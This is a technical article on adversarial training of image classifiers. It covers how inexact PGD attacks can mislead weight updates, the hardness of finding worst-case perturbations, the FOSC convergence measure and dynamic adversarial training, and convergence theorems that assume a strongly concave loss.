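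Running the attack from two random starts and keeping the better result fixes this problem. The attack then returns the lower maximum at most one time in four, and the weight drifts towards −1/300 from either side. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new start the next time it comes up. In this example, though, using one start at a time is not equivalent to using several at once, because it averages the gradients over both maxima, whereas φ depends only on the higher one.

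### A gradient of zero

A poor perturbation from the attack can also stop training. The appendix of *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with a single ReLU, squared loss and one training point whose input and target are both 0. The loss is f(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the gradient in θ is 2. At δ = 0, the slope in δ is zero, so the point satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum. The gradient in θ is also zero there, so the weight does not change.

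δ = 0 gives the lowest possible loss, and an attack that starts from the unperturbed input, as FGSM does, never leaves it. With a random start, PGD reaches δ = 1 from any positive δ and otherwise stays on the flat part, so half the updates are correct, half are zero, and training reaches the right answer at about half speed. When PGD stays on the flat part, it misses a loss of 1, which is a hundred times the initial gap in the two-maxima example. It still does less harm than the attack in that example, because a zero gradient does not push the weight the wrong way.

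### The defence by a smaller perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD may stop at a local maximum δ̂, and defended training on it in the same appendix as Corollary A.2. They considered a subset S′ of the perturbation set on which δ̂ is the global maximum, and applied Danskin's theorem to S′. The gradient at δ̂ then gives a descent direction for the robust loss against an attacker confined to S′. They concluded that if δ̂ fools the network, the update lowers the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

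The first half of this argument is right, apart from ties, but it proves little. S′ could contain only δ̂, in which case the argument reduces to the fact that a small gradient step lowers the function whose gradient it follows. The robust loss on S′ is a different function from φ and never exceeds it. If S′ is the left half of the interval in the two-maxima example, the robust loss on S′ is 0.99 − θ, which falls at every step while φ rises.

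S′ also depends on where the attack ended, so it can change from one step to the next. If training starts again at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, and the attack returns δ = −1 twice and then δ = 1, the weight goes to 0.1, to 0.2 and back to 0. The first two steps lower the loss at δ = −1 from 0.99 to 0.79, and the third lowers the loss at δ = 1 from 1.4 to 1. Each step makes the progress that the S′ argument predicts, but the weight ends where it began, so no single objective has decreased and the argument cannot support a proof of convergence.

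### What the restarts measured

The experimental half of the defence is stronger. Mądry and colleagues ran the restart experiment mentioned earlier, with 100,000 random starts per image, on five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image clustered narrowly and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In a smaller set of plots, with 20 runs per image, the clustering was clearest on CIFAR-10.

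Even differences within the cluster can decide whether an image is misclassified. The robust MNIST network's accuracy against 40 steps of PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. So for about 2.8% of the test images, a single start failed but another would have succeeded.

Restarts also provide little evidence about maxima that few starting points lead to. If 100,000 uniform starts all miss a maximum, we can be 95% confident that the region leading to it fills less than about 0.003% of the perturbation set. In high dimensions, a region can easily be that small. For example, a region that requires only 20 pixels to start in the correct half of their range fills about a millionth of the set, and 100,000 starts would miss it nine times in ten.

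The more serious limitation for training is that the experiment compared losses rather than gradients. The gradient has a component for every weight, so two perturbations with the same loss can have different gradients. Suppose two perturbations of a cat image each leave the probability of "cat" at 0.5, but one gives the remaining 0.5 to "dog" and the other to "frog". Both losses are ln 2, but the gradients with respect to the three class scores are 60° apart. Nearby perturbations would have similar gradients if the gradient in θ changed little with δ, but the maxima that PGD found were about as far apart as random points. In an ℓ∞ set with many pixels, this is about 41% of the greatest possible distance. The loss also dipped along the line between two maxima, as in the two-maxima example.

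There is some reason to hope that the conflict is milder in classifiers. Let p and p′ be the probabilities that the network assigns at two perturbations of the same image, y the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and h and h′ the inputs to the last layer. With cross-entropy, the two gradients in that layer's weights have the inner product

[(p − y) · (p′ − y)] × (h · h′)

The first factor is never negative, because p − y and p′ − y are both negative or zero for the correct class and both positive or zero for the others. The second is never negative if h and h′ are ReLU outputs. So in the last layer, a small step that lowers the loss at one perturbation does not raise it at another perturbation of the same image. This guarantee does not extend to earlier layers, and one cannot tell from histograms of losses whether the gradients in those layers agree.

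### Why no attack can promise the maximum

A ReLU network is linear in its input as long as no unit switches on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, linear programming finds the largest score quickly. But N units have up to 2ᴺ patterns, and different patterns can have different maxima.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case by building networks that compute Boolean formulas. A small construction shows the idea. In the problem 3SAT, each of m clauses joins three of n true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Give each variable a pixel xᵢ, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Set the original image to ½ everywhere and the budget to ½, so that each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. For clause c, let s_c(x)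 add up the values of its three terms, counting a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. Take as the loss

Σ_c [1 − ReLU(1 − s_c(x))] + Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½|

Since |xᵢ − ½| = ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ), one hidden layer can compute this. Each clause contributes at most 1 and each pixel at most ½, so the loss cannot exceed m + n/2. It reaches this value only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding the pixels shows that the maximum is at most m + n/2 − 1. An attack that guaranteed a value gap below 1 would therefore solve 3SAT, so no polynomial-time attack can guarantee this unless P = NP.

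Related proofs close off several escape routes:

- *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that maximising the training loss of a ReLU network over a box of perturbations is NP-hard, a result it credits essentially to Katz and colleagues.
- *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for the ℓ1 norm, even approximating the smallest damaging perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, for n neurons, is hard.
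- *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a bound on the output is hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of inputs that contains an open set.
- *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible as the number of inputs grows, even if the weights are small and sparse.

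An exact attack that took no computation would not make training easy either. Marro and Lombardi show that finding weights that make a network robust on even one input belongs to a class of problems, Σ₂ᴾ, that most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. They acknowledge that their proofs use networks chosen for the purpose, which may or may not be likely to arise in practice. Trained networks could be much easier to attack optimally, and this can be checked directly on small ones.

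### PGD against exact solvers

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact solver that gives each ReLU a binary variable for whether it is off or on. The solver omits this variable for units it can prove never switch within the perturbation set. On an MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, trained against PGD, only about 55 units per image still needed the variable. The solver determined whether each image in the test set had an adversarial example, taking about ten hours in total on eight processors. It found an adversarial example wherever PGD did, and some that PGD missed. The other rows below are for convolutional networks trained on a bound from linear programming (LP) instead of an attack.

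| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 7% |
| LP bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| LP bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| LP bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| LP bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD rarely failed when a perturbation much smaller than ε could fool the network, but it often failed when the smallest such perturbation was close to ε, presumably because few starting points then lead to an adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* points out that one could exploit this to train a network that only appears robust, by making its adversarial perturbations as large as ε allows.

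More steps and restarts do not always help. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 starts. An exact solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two. This perturbation was in a corner of the perturbation set, which steps of fixed length can jump past. Over much of the set, the gradient also did not point toward it.

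Sign-based PGD may not even reach a local maximum. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step often ends in a cycle on the boundary of the set when it cannot break an image. For example, if the loss along one coordinate peaks at 0.01 and the step is 0.04, an attack at −0.01 alternates between −0.01 and 0.03 forever.

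In other comparisons, attacks came closer to the exact worst case. Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the smallest adversarial perturbation they found with the exact one. On average, the pool overestimated its size by between 2.04% and 4.65%. Running seven attacks is a much more thorough search than the single short run that is practical during training. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) used attacks to estimate how far pairs of reinforcement-learning networks can disagree. Iterative PGD matched the exact answer for 104 of 120 pairs, and a one-step attack matched it for 70.

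These results suggest that on small networks PGD usually comes close to the maximum, and that the minority of cases where it misses grows with the budget. They don't show whether the misses move the weights in the wrong direction during training, because they concern errors and distances rather than weight gradients. An exact solver that maximised the training loss itself could answer this for networks of this size, since one more gradient computation at its solution would give g* · ĝ for each image.

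For larger networks, the exact maximum is mostly impractical to compute. The same solver left about 3% of the MNIST test images undecided on a PGD-trained convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, and took nearly 40 times as long per image as on an LP-trained network of the same design. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by the ensemble of attacks used in the benchmark RobustBench, but different attacks can miss the same adversarial examples. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), faster verifiers fail to certify some inputs on which PGD-trained networks are robust, so the gap between an attack's result and a certificate can include the verifier's error as well as the attack's.

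## How can one measure how well an attack has solved its problem?

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is a substitute for the value gap ν, which is not observed during training. It needs only the gradient at the point the attack returns, and it estimates how much the loss could still rise within the perturbation set. A large FOSC usually means that the attack stopped too early, but the value gap can be any size even when FOSC is zero.

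### A gradient test for a bounded set

On a bounded set, the loss often reaches its maximum on the boundary, where it would still increase if the perturbation could go further. The gradient norm is therefore an unreliable test of whether an attack has finished, although it is a natural one without constraints, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero at a maximum. In the earlier two-pixel example, with loss 1 + 2δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 10δ₁δ₂ and ε = 0.1, the gradient at the maximiser (0.10, −0.10) is (3, −0.6). The only point where the gradient is zero, (0.04, 0.20), is outside the set. The norm is also larger at the maximiser (3.06) than at the unperturbed image (2.04), so this test would wrongly indicate that the attack had moved further from a solution.

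What matters is whether the gradient points towards perturbations that the attacker may still use. Wang and colleagues took their test from Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe, who published a method for optimising over a bounded set in 1956. The method replaces the function with its tangent plane at the current point and finds the highest point of the plane within the set. The rise to that point is the Frank-Wolfe gap. For one image, with g = ∇_δ f(θ, δ̂) at the attack's answer δ̂, it is

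FOSC = max { (δ − δ̂) · g : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Only δ · g depends on δ. It is largest when each pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, which gives ε‖g‖₁. Hence

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ̂ · g

With ε = 0.1 and the gradient fixed at g = (3, −1), ε‖g‖₁ is 0.4. At the perturbation δ̂ = (0.1, 0.05), δ̂ · g = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so FOSC is 0.15. All of it comes from the second pixel, which can still move from 0.05 to −0.1. At (0.1, −0.1), δ̂ · g = 0.4 and FOSC is 0, although the norm of the gradient is the same. In general, FOSC is the sum over all pixels of the distance each can still move uphill times the magnitude of its slope. It is zero exactly when every pixel either has zero slope or has reached its uphill limit.

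For the two-pixel loss, where the gradient does change, the attacks give these values:

| Perturbation | Gradient | FOSC | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), unperturbed | (2, 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| (0.10, 0.10), FGSM | (1, −0.6) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (0.08, −0.02), PGD | (2.2, −0.4) | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| (0.10, −0.06), PGD one step later | (2.6, −0.6) | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| (0.10, −0.10), maximiser | (3, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

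FOSC is close to the value gap here because the loss is nearly linear over such a small set. If the loss were concave in δ, it would never rise above its tangent plane, so the true gain could not exceed the linear estimate and ν ≤ FOSC would always hold. The loss in the table is not concave, and FOSC is smaller than the gap in two of the rows.

The closed form also assumes that every pixel can move by ε in either direction. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel cannot get darker, so the formula may count a gain that no attack can achieve. Using each pixel's actual limits fixes this. The correction matters most on MNIST, where most of the image is black.

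### FOSC over the course of training

Wang and colleagues first checked whether FOSC tracks the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. This evidence is limited because the groups contain different images, so some of the difference may come from how hard the images are to classify.

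They also followed 20 images through the steps of the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. This gives FOSC a practical advantage over the loss, since a final loss of 1.5 may be the maximum for one image and far below the maximum for another.

Among training runs with different attack step sizes, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the FOSC values of these runs were more concentrated near zero in the last epoch. The loss distributions were almost identical for all step sizes, so one could not have identified the better attack from the loss.

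In runs of 120 epochs (passes through the training set), FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network overfits to strong attacks early on. To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust, and late in training the share of perturbations with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

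The experiment supports starting with a weak attack, but it doesn't establish the explanation. FOSC is proportional to the gradient, so it is also low when the network's output barely changes with the input, which may be true after only ten epochs. In that case, the early attacks could have had a low FOSC without being especially strong.

### Dynamic adversarial training

Wang and colleagues turned these observations into a training method that sets a target for FOSC and lowers it as training proceeds. In epoch t, the target is

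cₜ = max(c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0)

They set c_max to 0.5, and suggested estimating it from the average FOSC of a batch of weak perturbations, such as those from FGSM. On CIFAR-10 the target reached zero at epoch T′ = 100 of 120. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. Start PGD from a random perturbation of each image.
2. After every PGD step, compute FOSC for each image.
3. Stop perturbing an image once its FOSC is below cₜ, and continue with the others for at most ten steps.
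4. Update the weights using the resulting perturbations.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison in step 3, so it would keep perturbing exactly the images that already meet the target. The paper's text and a comment in the pseudocode both give the rule as above.

In the two-pixel example, a target of 0.1 would stop PGD at (0.08, −0.02), and a target of 0.05 would stop it one step later. Once the target is zero, no image can fall below it, so the last 20 epochs are ordinary PGD training. The test adds little computation because the next PGD step needs the same gradient.

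On CIFAR-10, the method had these accuracies, in percent. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, maximises the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the correct one, here with 30 steps of PGD.

| Network | Training | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Standard PGD | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
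| WideResNet | Standard PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

On MNIST the gain against 20-step PGD was smaller, from 90.62% to 91.27%. Wang and colleagues tested an older curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps over time. Against 20-step PGD, it gained only 0.10 points on the eight-layer network and 0.26 on the WideResNet. This suggests that controlling FOSC has some benefit beyond moving from weak attacks to strong ones.

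Mądry and colleagues had published the WideResNet baseline of 45.8%, which turned out to be easy to beat. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), which shares five authors with the dynamic training paper, reported new results for both methods on a slightly deeper WideResNet. Standard training reached 52.68% against 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 49.31% at the end of training. Even the lower figure is 3.5 points above the old baseline, more than the 2.9 points that dynamic training had originally gained over it.

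Dynamic training was still ahead, but at the end of training its lead shrank as the attacks got stronger:

| Attack | Standard, final | Dynamic, final | Lead | Lead at best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.31 | 51.70 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.03 | 50.07 | 1.04 | 2.57 |
| C&W | 48.47 | 49.27 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

When the attack could use the gradients of the network under test, the lead against C&W was below one point in every CIFAR-10 comparison in the two papers. TRADES and the MART method that Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed both did better than dynamic training against all of these attacks.

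*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a tougher test made up of a fixed set of four attacks, and applied it to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. Dynamic training was not among the methods tested. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.04% instead of the reported 47.04%. A lead of two or three points under PGD is about as large as this correction, so it is weak evidence of a lead in true robustness.

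Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, objected that someone has to tune the FOSC schedule by hand. They instead stop PGD as soon as it fools the network, or a few steps later, so the attack automatically runs longer as the network becomes harder to fool. With the same training budget of 8/255, their method reached 46.13% accuracy against 20-step PGD, below the 48.70% published for dynamic training. It overtook dynamic training, with 49.86%, only when they doubled the training budget. *AdAUC* (2022) applies the FOSC schedule to classifiers for data with rare classes, where the aim is to rank positive examples above negative ones.

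### When FOSC misleads

FOSC depends on the gradient at a single point, so it cannot distinguish the global maximum from any other local maximum. In the earlier two-maxima example, the attack kept returning δ = −1 while the value gap grew from 0.01 to 3.01 over ten training steps, but FOSC at δ = −1 stayed exactly zero.

It is also zero at saddle points and at minima inside the set. In the earlier example with a single ReLU, a dynamic schedule would stop the attack immediately at δ = 0, where the loss is lowest.

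A saturated loss has a similar effect. When a network assigns probability p to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, so at p = 0.9999 FOSC is tiny even if the attack has barely started. Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a published CIFAR-10 model, where the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate for correctly classified images. An attack on the cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. The closed form gives a FOSC near zero on such images, although about half of those still classified correctly after the cross-entropy attack had adversarial examples. Dividing the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made PGD much more effective.

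FOSC depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies FOSC by ten but leaves the path of sign-based PGD unchanged, so a threshold such as 0.5 does not carry over from one loss or network to another. Wang and colleagues describe FOSC as affine invariant, which is true for changes of input coordinates but not for changes in the scale of the loss. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ gives a ratio between 0 and 2, which is 0.375 in the first example above. This ratio would remain large for an unfinished attack on a saturated loss, as long as the gradient is not exactly zero, but it would still be zero at the wrong maximum.

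FOSC can also be large when the attack has almost succeeded, because the loss of a ReLU network has kinks. Suppose the loss along one pixel is −|δ − 0.05| and ε = 0.1. At δ = 0.051 the value gap is only 0.001, but the slope is −1 and FOSC is 0.151. FOSC is this large because it extends the slope at δ = 0.051 all the way to δ = −0.1, although the loss falls as δ decreases below 0.05.

Despite such false alarms, a sudden rise in FOSC can reveal a real problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used TRADES to train ten networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. TRADES trains on unperturbed images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on perturbed and unperturbed ones. In seven of the ten networks, accuracy was at least eight points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack,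 which searches at random and uses no gradients. When an attack without gradients lowers accuracy that much further than one with them, the gradients are probably misleading, which is called gradient masking.

One of these networks had higher accuracy than a normal one under ten-step PGD (28.72% versus 24.41%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (10.42% versus 20.27%). In a run of this kind, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while the accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in normal runs.

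### Bounds on the value gap

Other measures of attack quality bound different errors:

| Measure | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| FOSC | The first-order gain left at δ̂; also the value gap from above, if the loss is concave in δ |
| Restarts and adaptive-step attacks | The value gap from below |
| Residuals of a constrained solver | Violation of the constraints and, approximately, distance from stationarity |
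| Certified upper bounds | The value gap from above |

If one run of an attack ends at a loss of 1.2 and another reaches 1.5, the value gap of the first is at least 0.3, whatever the shape of the loss. Restarts give such lower bounds with little computation, but if all the runs miss the same maximum, the bound can be zero while the true gap is large.

An attack that adapts its step size can give a better bound. Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models they examined most closely, PGD with a fixed step levelled off at a lower loss than APGD at every step size they tried, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that an attack has found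 the maximum.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in their tests. Across 43 models, the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest left an average accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised the cross-entropy. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, whereas switching to the C&W loss with the fixed step lowered it to 50.42%. Training minimises the cross-entropy, but attacks on another loss are still useful for measuring its value gap. Their perturbations come from the same set, so the cross-entropy at any of them is a lower bound on the maximum.

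AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with Square Attack and a method that looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls it a popular benchmark, and attributes this partly to its automatic convergence checks. These checks adjust the step size within a fixed limit of 100 iterations, which may be too small. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran APGD for longer on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet, and found that the default limit usually stopped it before it reached its best loss. Even 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet were not always enough.

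The same paper adapts PyGRANSO, an existing general solver for constrained problems, which stops when two residuals are small. One measures how far the perturbation violates the constraints, and the other estimates how far it is from a stationary point. The experiments used a tolerance of 0.01 for both, and if a run reaches its iteration limit first, the residuals show that it has not met the tolerances. The stationarity test derives from gradient sampling, which combines gradients from several nearby points. In the kink example, the slopes of +1 and −1 on the two sides cancel, so the residual correctly falls to zero, whereas FOSC would be large. Like FOSC, however, the test is local, so a poor local maximum also passes it.

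Bounding the value gap from above requires an upper bound on the maximum. Verification methods obtain one by maximising a simpler function that never falls below the loss. If this gives a bound U, the value gap is at most U − f(θ, δ̂). An exact solver makes U equal to the maximum, but exact solvers work only for small networks.

Lower and upper bounds together can give a narrow range for how often an attack fails. One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested was certified to have at least 93.32% accuracy under any allowed perturbation. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed an existing adversarial perturbation on at most 0.64% of the test images. The network's developers had reported 96.38% with their own attack, which must therefore have missed one on between about 2.4% and 3.1% of the images. This network was trained to make the certificate tight. For networks trained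 only against attacks, much of U − f(θ, δ̂) may come from the verifier's error rather than the attack's.

A tight bound on the value gap does not guarantee a useful weight update. In the two-maxima example, a gap of 0.01 was enough to reverse the sign of the weight gradient. If the loss is strongly concave in δ, FOSC can bound the error in that gradient. A small FOSC then means that δ̂ is close to the unique maximiser, so if the weight gradient changes smoothly with δ, the gradient at δ̂ is close to the gradient at the maximiser. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes strong concavity.

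## What can be proved when the attack's problem is concave or nearly so?

If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, it has only one local maximum, and adversarial training with an inexact attack comes close to a stationary point of the robust loss φ. Wang and colleagues proved this for their dynamic training method. The proof is sound, but no ReLU network trained with cross-entropy satisfies the strong concavity assumption.

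### From a small FOSC to a small gradient error

For fixed weights, the loss is μ-strongly concave if any two allowed perturbations δ and δ′ satisfy

f(θ, δ′) ≤ f(θ, δ) + (δ′ − δ) · ∇_δ f(θ, δ) − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

The first two terms on the right are the height, at δ′, of the plane tangent to the loss at δ. The loss at δ′ must lie below this plane by at least μ/2 times the squared distance between δ and δ′. Norms without a subscript are Euclidean here.

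Apply the inequality from the attack's answer δ̂ to the maximiser δ*, apply it again from δ* to δ̂, and add the results. The losses cancel, which leaves

μ‖δ* − δ̂‖² ≤ (δ* − δ̂) · ∇_δ f(θ, δ̂) + (δ̂ − δ*) · ∇_δ f(θ, δ*)

The term with the gradient at δ̂ is the first-order gain from moving δ̂ to δ*. FOSC is the largest such gain within the perturbation set, so if FOSC is at most τ, this term is at most τ as well. The term with the gradient at δ* is at most zero, because no allowed direction leads uphill from a maximiser. Hence

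‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ √(τ/μ)

Because of the square root, bringing δ̂ ten times closer to δ* can require a FOSC a hundred times smaller. The bound can't be improved, as an example with one pixel shows. If the loss is −(μ/2)(δ − ε)², the maximum is at the edge of the set, δ = ε. At a distance d from the maximum, the slope is μd and FOSC is μd², so when FOSC equals τ, the distance is exactly √(τ/μ).

Now suppose that the weight gradient changes by at most L_θδ per unit change in δ. Danskin's theorem gives ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ*), so the gradient that training uses, ĝ = ∇_θ f(θ, δ̂), satisfies

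‖ĝ − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ L_θδ √(τ/μ)

Under strong concavity, unlike in the two-maxima example, a FOSC of zero therefore means an exact gradient.

### The maximiser moves slowly

A proof of convergence also needs ∇φ to change gradually as the weights move, so the worst perturbation must not jump. Let δ₁ be the maximiser at θ₁ and δ₂ the maximiser at θ₂. At θ₁, no allowed direction leads uphill from δ₁. If the input gradient changes by at most L_δθ per unit change in the weights, then at θ₂ the first-order gain from moving δ₁ to δ₂ is at most L_δθ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖‖δ₂ − δ₁‖. By the argument of the previous subsection, this gain is at least μ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖². Dividing gives

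‖δ₂ − δ₁‖ ≤ (L_δθ/μ)‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

The gradient of φ therefore changes for two reasons. With the perturbation held fixed, it changes by at most some constant L_θθ per unit change in the weights. The movement of the maximiser adds at most L_θδ times L_δθ/μ. So φ is smooth, with constant

L = L_θθ + L_θδ L_δθ/μ

The earlier example f(θ, δ) = θδ, whose robust loss is |θ|, shows the effect of μ. If we subtract (μ/2)δ² from the loss, then for |θ| ≤ μ the maximiser is δ* = θ/μ and the robust loss is θ²/(2μ). This replaces the kink at θ = 0 with a parabola whose second derivative is 1/μ, the value of L in the formula. As μ shrinks, the parabola narrows towards a kink and the guarantee weakens.

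### The convergence theorem

Without minibatch noise, one more line finishes the argument. For a learning rate η of at most 1/L, the smoothness of φ gives

φ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ φ(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² + (η/2)‖ĝₜ − ∇φ(θₜ)‖²

The robust loss falls at every step where ‖∇φ(θₜ)‖ exceeds L_θδ√(τ/μ). When the norm is below this threshold, the gradient error caused by the attack can be larger than the true gradient, so the proof no longer guarantees that the loss falls.

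Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers minibatches. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of the minibatch gradient, Δ the difference between the initial robust loss and its minimum, and T the number of updates, which must be at least LΔ/σ². With the learning rate √(Δ/(TLσ²)),

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θδ²τ/μ

The left side is the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run. On the right, 4σ√(LΔ/T) comes from starting away from a stationary point and from sampling noise. It shrinks slowly as training continues, and halving the gradient length it allows takes 16 times as many updates. The other term comes from the attack and does not depend on T, so more training does not reduce it.

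If L_θδ = 10, μ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the floor is 2 × 100 × 0.01 / 1 = 2, so the theorem can't guarantee a typical gradient shorter than √2 ≈ 1.41. If we also set L_θθ = L_δθ = 10, σ = 1 and Δ = 2.3 for illustration, then L = 110 and the shrinking term is about 64/√T. That term falls to 2 after about a thousand updates, and after a million the whole bound is 2.06. From there, only a better attack can lower the bound noticeably. Guaranteeing a typical gradient length of 0.1 would require τ below 0.00005.

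A persistent attack error can keep the slope of φ from reaching zero, so the floor is not just an artifact of the proof. In the example θδ − ½δ², suppose the attack always returns δ̂ = θ − 0.1 instead of δ* = θ. The weight then settles at 0.1, where the slope of φ is 0.1, and stays there however long training lasts.

*Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for training spread over many machines. Adding machines or enlarging the batch shrinks the sampling error in the bound, but not the attack's error. The paper's two definitions of the attack's error need correcting. The main text uses the length of the input gradient, which can be large even at a maximiser on the boundary. The appendix uses a condition like FOSC but evaluates the gradient at δ* instead of δ̂, and every allowed perturbation satisfies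 the condition as printed.

Theorem 1 treats τ as a constant, but the same proof works with FOSC averaged over images and updates, so the theorem can be compared with the dynamic schedule. The schedule's FOSC target averages 0.21 over the 120 epochs, which puts the floor at 42 with the constants above, and the ten-step limit can stop an attack before it meets the target. Wang and colleagues report that late in dynamic training just over 40% of perturbations had a FOSC below 0.1, so even then the average was probably above 0.05. The true constants for their networks could be larger or smaller than the ones assumed here, but the theorem favours a schedule that is accurate throughout and does not explain why one that begins with weak attacks should beat it.

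They conclude that the algorithm can find a robust model θ_T if τ is small enough. The theorem doesn't prove this. It bounds only an average over the run, so the final weights could be worse than most of the earlier ones, and a stationary point can have a high robust loss.

### Buying concavity with a penalty

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* had already obtained strong concavity by changing what the attacker may do. In place of a hard budget, the attacker pays for distance and maximises

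f(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose the input gradient changes by at most L_δδ per unit change in δ. The loss then has upward curvature of at most L_δδ, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ is larger than L_δδ, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_δδ, and each step of gradient ascent shrinks the distance to the maximiser by a constant factor.

The paper's convergence theorem has the same form as Theorem 1, and Wang and colleagues modelled their proof on it. The floor is 2L_θδ²ν/(γ − L_δδ), where ν is the value gap of the penalised problem. Since ν never exceeds FOSC for a concave loss, this floor is at least as low as Wang and colleagues'. Their version has the advantage that one can compute FOSC during training.

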